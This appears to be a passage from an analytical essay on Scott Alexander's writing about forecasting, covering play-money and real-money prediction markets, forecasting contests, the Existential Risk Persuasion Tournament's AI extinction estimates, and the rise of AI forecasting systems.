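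This would avoid the cost of waiting, since a forecaster doesn't have to lock up any money. But Metaculus has dropped its weighted forecast, so its public figure for a distant question is no longer calculated the way Alexander recommended. Scoring also doesn't solve the extinction problem. A forecaster who cares only about points should say that extinction is almost impossible, because no one will be around to lose points if it happens. When a reader raised this kind of problem in Astral Codex Ten's comments, the reply was that Metaculus encourages people to give their true beliefs on such questions, which leaves the forecast dependent on their honesty.

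Alexander himself noticed a possible inconsistency in Metaculus's forecasts in January 2024. Metaculus gave an 11% chance to "Paperclipalypse", a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity (before 2050, as he understood it). But it gave only a 1.5% chance to human extinction from any cause by 2100. If he had read the first question correctly, the two figures couldn't both be right. He guessed that different people had answered each question.

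### How accurate play money has been

The same January 2024 post contains Alexander's best evidence for play money. It discusses Jeremiah Johnson's comparison, in *Asterisk Magazine*, of how well forecasters did on the 2022 American elections. Metaculus beat FiveThirtyEight, the election forecasting site Nate Silver founded. Manifold came close to FiveThirtyEight and beat all the real-money markets, two of which finished fourth and sixth. Johnson blamed the real-money markets' weaker results on people who bet on the candidate they liked, and on fees, long waits and betting limits that kept better-informed traders away. Alexander compared real-money markets to solar power in 1990, a young technology that was worse than the alternatives but that people knew how to improve.

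He later added a correction from Maxim Lott, who said that 2022 was unusual. Lott wrote in the comments that bettors had been slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight from 2016 to 2020, and that adding the 2022 results put FiveThirtyEight slightly ahead. The comparison shows that play money can compete with real money, but one election year isn't enough to establish that it is generally better.

It is also weak evidence about AGI forecasts, because the election forecasts were made just before each election, when nobody had long to wait for the result. Another commenter argued that Manifold did well on elections because its traders deferred to models like Silver's. Someone replied that finding the right person to defer to is a useful skill. That is fair, but finding that person is much easier when forecasters have records to compare, as they do for elections.

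Alexander's own Manifold questions about AI in 2028 have attracted thousands of traders, so play money doesn't always mean a thin market. With that many traders, someone is more likely to notice a careless bet. But the questions haven't resolved yet, and they had a well-known author and a wait of only a few years, advantages that most markets on AGI in 2050 lack.

### Real money arrives

By January 2026, monthly trading on real-money prediction markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions, Alexander reported in "The Monkey's Paw Curls" on Astral Codex Ten. That growth should have helped if too little money was the problem, but sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Polymarket also had a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week.

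Alexander had written in the 2022 FAQ that legal prediction markets probably wouldn't make gambling much worse, since Americans could already bet on sports and cryptocurrency. He now regretted his part in the boom. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," he wrote. He said in his defense that in 2021 he couldn't have expected a government to keep its usual limits on sports gambling while letting prediction markets ignore them.

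Alexander was disappointed by the new markets' choice of questions, not their accuracy. Traders had bet $6 million on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and he accepted their 20% as probably the best estimate available. But he wanted to know whether the AI bubble would pop, whether building bigger models would lead to AGI, whether AI would be misaligned, and whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. Some of his questions would take many years to settle, others depended on a condition, and others were hard to judge. He thought each problem had possible solutions, but that companies had little reason to look for them while sports made so much money. Polymarket had markets on who would have the best AI model, but none ran past the middle of the year, and the June one left out Google.

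Alexander still wanted a legal, easy-to-use site that followed Manifold's original plan of user-run questions, but with real money. Manifold had partly moved towards this in 2024, when it announced prizes that users could exchange for cash. Its user numbers had been fairly flat, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that some users feared it would become more like a casino. By January 2026 Manifold was telling Alexander that it wouldn't add real-money markets because Polymarket and Kalshi already dominated. Polymarket didn't want user-created questions, partly because of regulation and partly because badly written ones would hurt its reputation. Alexander called the idea "a billion dollar bill waiting to be picked up", though he also hoped that AI forecasters might make play money good enough.

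Polymarket had reason to be cautious. In 2022, a commenter asked Alexander what would stop user-created questions from becoming mostly scams once real money was involved. In 2026, Manifold users created fake markets just to collect interest in mana, which suggests that the commenter's concern was reasonable.

In March 2026 Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that Stephen Grugett of Manifold was helping to launch MNX, a cryptocurrency exchange for financial contracts about AI. Grugett hoped to attract people who wanted to insure themselves against risks, so the exchange wouldn't have to rely on gamblers. One contract lets people bet on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of the year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Traders bet real money on AI progress and wait only months for the result.

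## Whom to trust when forecasters and AI specialists disagree

Alexander runs a yearly forecasting contest, partly to learn whether to trust one good forecaster or a combination of many ordinary ones. For the first, he asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, with up to five minutes for each question. The plain average of their answers outscored 84% of participants (Astral Codex Ten, *Who Predicted 2022?*, 2023). In the next contest, which had 50 questions and about 3,300 entrants, the average outscored 95% of participants (Astral Codex Ten, *Who Predicted 2023?*, 2024).

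| Forecast | Percentile, 2022 contest | Percentile, 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all participants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety | | 98th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold) |
| Metaculus | | 99.5th |

Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 80% and another gave it 40%. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.20 on average, but the squared error of their average forecast, 60%, is 0.16. If both had said 40%, averaging would have gained nothing, because it doesn't reduce a mistake that everyone shares.

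Alexander mainly concluded from the 2023 contest that Metaculus beats markets, superforecasters and the plain average, and probably Samotsvety too. One year is weak evidence for a ranking, as the markets' fall from the 99.5th percentile in 2022 to the 89th in 2023 suggests. Their 2022 score was inflated because traders could research for as long as they liked. In 2023 Manifold's markets averaged about 150 traders each, and they did worse than the median answer of 150 randomly chosen participants would have. "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" Alexander wrote, and asked someone to check.

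He trusts individual winners even less. He compared the 508 entries in the first contest to lottery tickets, each with a chance of beating the markets by coincidence. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, had treated the contest as a gamble. Kupyn thought people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion and that an invasion would also move inflation and asset prices, so he raised his answers on all of them together. He expected that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded. Five of the 15 top scorers from 2022 entered again the next year and averaged the 88th percentile, which is good but well below the top. Even the list of 2023 winners depended on how the organisers read an ambiguous scoring rule, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*.

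Forecasting skill shows over several contests. Peter Wildeford came 20th in the first, finished in the top 2% in the second and won the 2025 contest against 2,974 others, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. Any one of these results alone would not have been enough to identify him as a skilled forecaster.

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the most accurate sources on a ceasefire in Ukraine would be Putin and Zelensky, and that the best public source might be a scholar who had spent a lifetime studying the region. His contests measured how accurate people could be with public information and a few minutes' thought. They didn't show that a crowd knows more than a specialist, or whom to trust when people with good forecasting records disagree with specialists about AI.

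### The extinction tournament

Forecasters and AI specialists disagreed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, co-founded the institute. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, then discussed their answers in teams. Because nobody could be paid after human extinction for having predicted it, the organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

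The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although the two groups had months to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding.

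Alexander had put existential risk from AI at 33% earlier in 2023, far above both groups' estimates, though existential risk can include disasters that leave survivors. In "The Extinction Tournament", his post about the results that July, he said the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". Readers quoted him in the comments on Astral Codex Ten as considering two responses to such a study. He could take the inside view and rely on his own judgement of the arguments, or take the outside view, treating himself as one fallible person among many and moving towards the consensus. One compromise was to act on the outside view but keep a separate inside-view estimate, to avoid the kind of information cascade he had feared on Metaculus.

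In a post excerpted at length on the archive page *GPT-4*, Alexander gave several reasons for doubting the superforecasters' low figure. He noted that superforecasters and specialists largely agreed where past data existed, as for natural pandemics and climate change, but disagreed about events that had never happened. He was also unimpressed by some of the sceptical arguments, such as that AI would never understand causality or that recent progress was hype. The superforecasters had already underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. They had also expected an AI to pass the tournament's Turing test in 2060, while the specialists expected this in 2045, and Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close.

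These misses show that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, but that wasn't the main dispute. Most participants already expected AGI by 2100. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the tournament, and Alexander calculated that the same proportional rise would take the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%. He doubted they would move even that far, and the few whom the organisers called back in May 2023 mostly hadn't. He concluded that bad incentives or stupidity couldn't explain the gap, which he called "a real, strong disagreement."

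Participants were harsher about the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. Another participant complained on Astral Codex Ten that the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. A third participant said only about one in three members of his group had joined the discussion, and one member thought humanity couldn't die out unless God chose to end the world. A biology specialist admitted to copying everyone else's forecasts on the AI questions, so some of the apparent agreement wasn't independent.

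The specialists weren't a neutral sample either. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. They also pointed out that about 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with AI risk, compared with only 9% of superforecasters. Alexander suspected that Metaculus's higher risk estimates came from a similar mix of users, so if that is a reason to discount Metaculus, it also applies to the specialists.

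One commenter tried to settle the disagreement by looking at track records. Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Wildeford, whom Alexander had singled out for their contest results, all gave AI a higher chance of causing catastrophe than the average superforecaster did. The commenter conceded that this was a tiny sample from overlapping communities. The argument also depends on skill at one-year questions carrying over to questions about 2100, which is the point in dispute.

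### What the short-range questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both superforecasters and specialists easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

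This weakens Alexander's argument from training costs. He had picked out one question the superforecasters got wrong and another, the Turing test, that hadn't resolved. Across all 38 questions, the specialists had no clear advantage. But those questions covered several kinds of risk, so the specialists could have had an advantage on AI that doesn't show in the total.

Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes earlier forecasts of AI test scores. The actual results fell at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible, and the paper's author and the AI experts the author had talked to had also expected less progress. In the extinction tournament, the two groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on three such tests by 2030. People who agree about test scores can still disagree about extinction, so scoring their test forecasts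 can't show who is right about extinction.

The organisers hope to compare accuracy on questions that settle in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The comparison would eventually show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over thirty, but it won't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3% now.

### Machines as forecasters

In the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described AI forecasters that companies had built by giving language models research tools and a long series of prompts. Alexander asked one from FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

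Alexander compared AI with people more generally using a Metaculus chart on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scores zero and professional forecasters score 36. The chart covers ordinary models without special tools, and Metaculus had estimated that good tools were worth nine months of progress. Alexander therefore extended the trend to July 2026, added nine months and got about 31 for the best AI forecasters. The trend was rising by 0.9 points a month, which would close the five-point gap with professionals in about six months.

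The bonus for tools accounts for about eight of those 31 points, but this estimate is uncertain. It comes from the autumn 2025 tournament, where the five best bots beat the same kind of model without their tools by 5 to 11 points a question. With a bonus of 5, the best AI forecasters would score about 28 and need nine months to catch up, while a bonus of 11 would bring them to about 34 and cut the wait to a little over two months. Alexander noted that the estimate was about nine months old, and people in the field told him it was too low. Tournament results fit that view. Metaculus's best bot with a single simple prompt came second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but its best such bot came only 18th by spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

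Alexander's other evidence was the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Partway through the summer Cup, the same bot had dropped to 40th. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were still in the top ten. Alexander called the contest a "statistical dead heat", but with this much turnover, the standings are about as consistent with a modest human lead as with a tie. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, but a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

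He also reported that the founder of one AI forecasting company had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed it, but he didn't think it proved superhuman judgement. A bot can look for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets a week, while a person needs hours to find and analyse one. His point about lottery tickets also applies, since founders whose bots lost everything have less reason to talk about their results.

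When Metaculus matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots, the professionals won every time. In four quarterly matches from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. Each figure could be off by about ten points, so the gap may not have widened, but it wasn't closing quickly. The professionals won again in Metaculus's spring 2026 results. These results are compatible with Alexander's estimate, which concerns the best individual AI forecasters. But his contests had shown that good forecasters gain a lot by combining their answers, so someone who can afford a team of professionals still has a reason to hire one.

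### Is there room above the best humans?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance events that nobody can foresee, and that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

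Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on most things, but he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about their prediction about AI forecasting longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. As a test, he proposed watching whether AI forecasters keep improving after they match the best humans. If they stop there, Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about other skills too; if not, people should worry about those skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

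The professionals' wins over the bots don't yet support Kapoor and Narayanan, because bots that are still below human level don't show how good AI forecasting can get. Bots matching the professionals wouldn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan either. They would be wrong only if AI clearly beat good human teams on geopolitical questions, so profits in finance or a bot's win over individuals in one Cup wouldn't be enough.

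Readers made the related objection that some systems are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but that six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990. He accepted that a limit exists and said nobody knew whether humans were close to it. That seems right, and it makes his trend line weak evidence about what happens beyond the human level.

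### What would be left for markets

In January 2026, in a passage on the archive page *Forecasting Research Institute*, Alexander considered the possibility that prediction markets existed only to train and test AI forecasters and could then "wither away" into sports gambling. By the summer he saw a larger role for them. He argued that anyone who wants an accurate answer will be able to ask an AI, but people will still need a canonical one, because one person's AI may say that a candidate will be a great president while another's says the opposite. Companies or governments might bias their models, or the training data might introduce bias. A market would show which AI wins the others' money, and its price would combine their opinions.

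He also expected AI to fix markets that have too few traders. Most questions offer too little money to attract skilled people, but AI forecasters cost almost nothing to run. Hundreds of them could bet on every question, including questions from ordinary users, until the error was as small as possible.

Cheap AI labour would solve only part of the problem. A professional trader pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that trading faster doesn't necessarily make more money, because of trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the risk of a dispute over how a question resolves. If the best offer to buy is at 20% and the best to sell is at 80%, the market doesn't provide much of a forecast. Other commenters added the cost of locking up money until a market resolves, which AI wouldn't remove for a market on AGI in 2050. A hundred bots running on the same two or three models will also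 tend to make the same mistakes, and neither averaging nor trading will remove them.

### The treaty

Alexander hoped that people would trust a machine more than a human expert, since a forecast of 11% sounds natural from a computer and a computer may seem less partisan. But he was pessimistic, because people already ignore the AI on their phones. He became an example himself when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's forecaster gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that his movement had recently gone "all in" on achieving such a treaty.

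Alexander had an "uh oh" moment, but decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. They have mostly been tested on simple questions about the next election or the next year's wars. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. Still, he admitted that rejecting the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview was "a bad look".

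The first part of his defence is reasonable. The extinction tournament showed that scores on short-range questions are a poor guide to accuracy on long-range ones, and the rough agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence if the systems rely on similar models and sources. But whether two governments will sign a treaty is a fairly ordinary geopolitical question. Alexander doesn't mention a deadline, and if it were near, the question would fall within the time range already tested.

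Alexander also hadn't applied the same standard to colds. Whether a new philanthropic project will halve respiratory infections by 2040 is a long-range question about something unprecedented, yet he called the agreement between the forecasters "not bad" after noting that one would ideally wait until 2040 to check. His point about AI experts doesn't justify the difference in treatment, because the specialists and superforecasters in the tournament were about equally accurate overall, and knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing what the Chinese government will sign. He was more willing to trust a forecast that favoured him, as he had been in his argument with Gary Marcus.

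A low forecast needn't have troubled Alexander so much. Campaigning for a treaty with a 1% chance can be worthwhile if the treaty matters enough and the campaign makes it noticeably more likely. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested separate forecasts, such as 10% if people make a serious effort and 1% if they give up. Neither treaty forecast is split this way. After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his post, the company added a feature for cause-and-effect questions, so he could ask how much his movement's money would change the odds.
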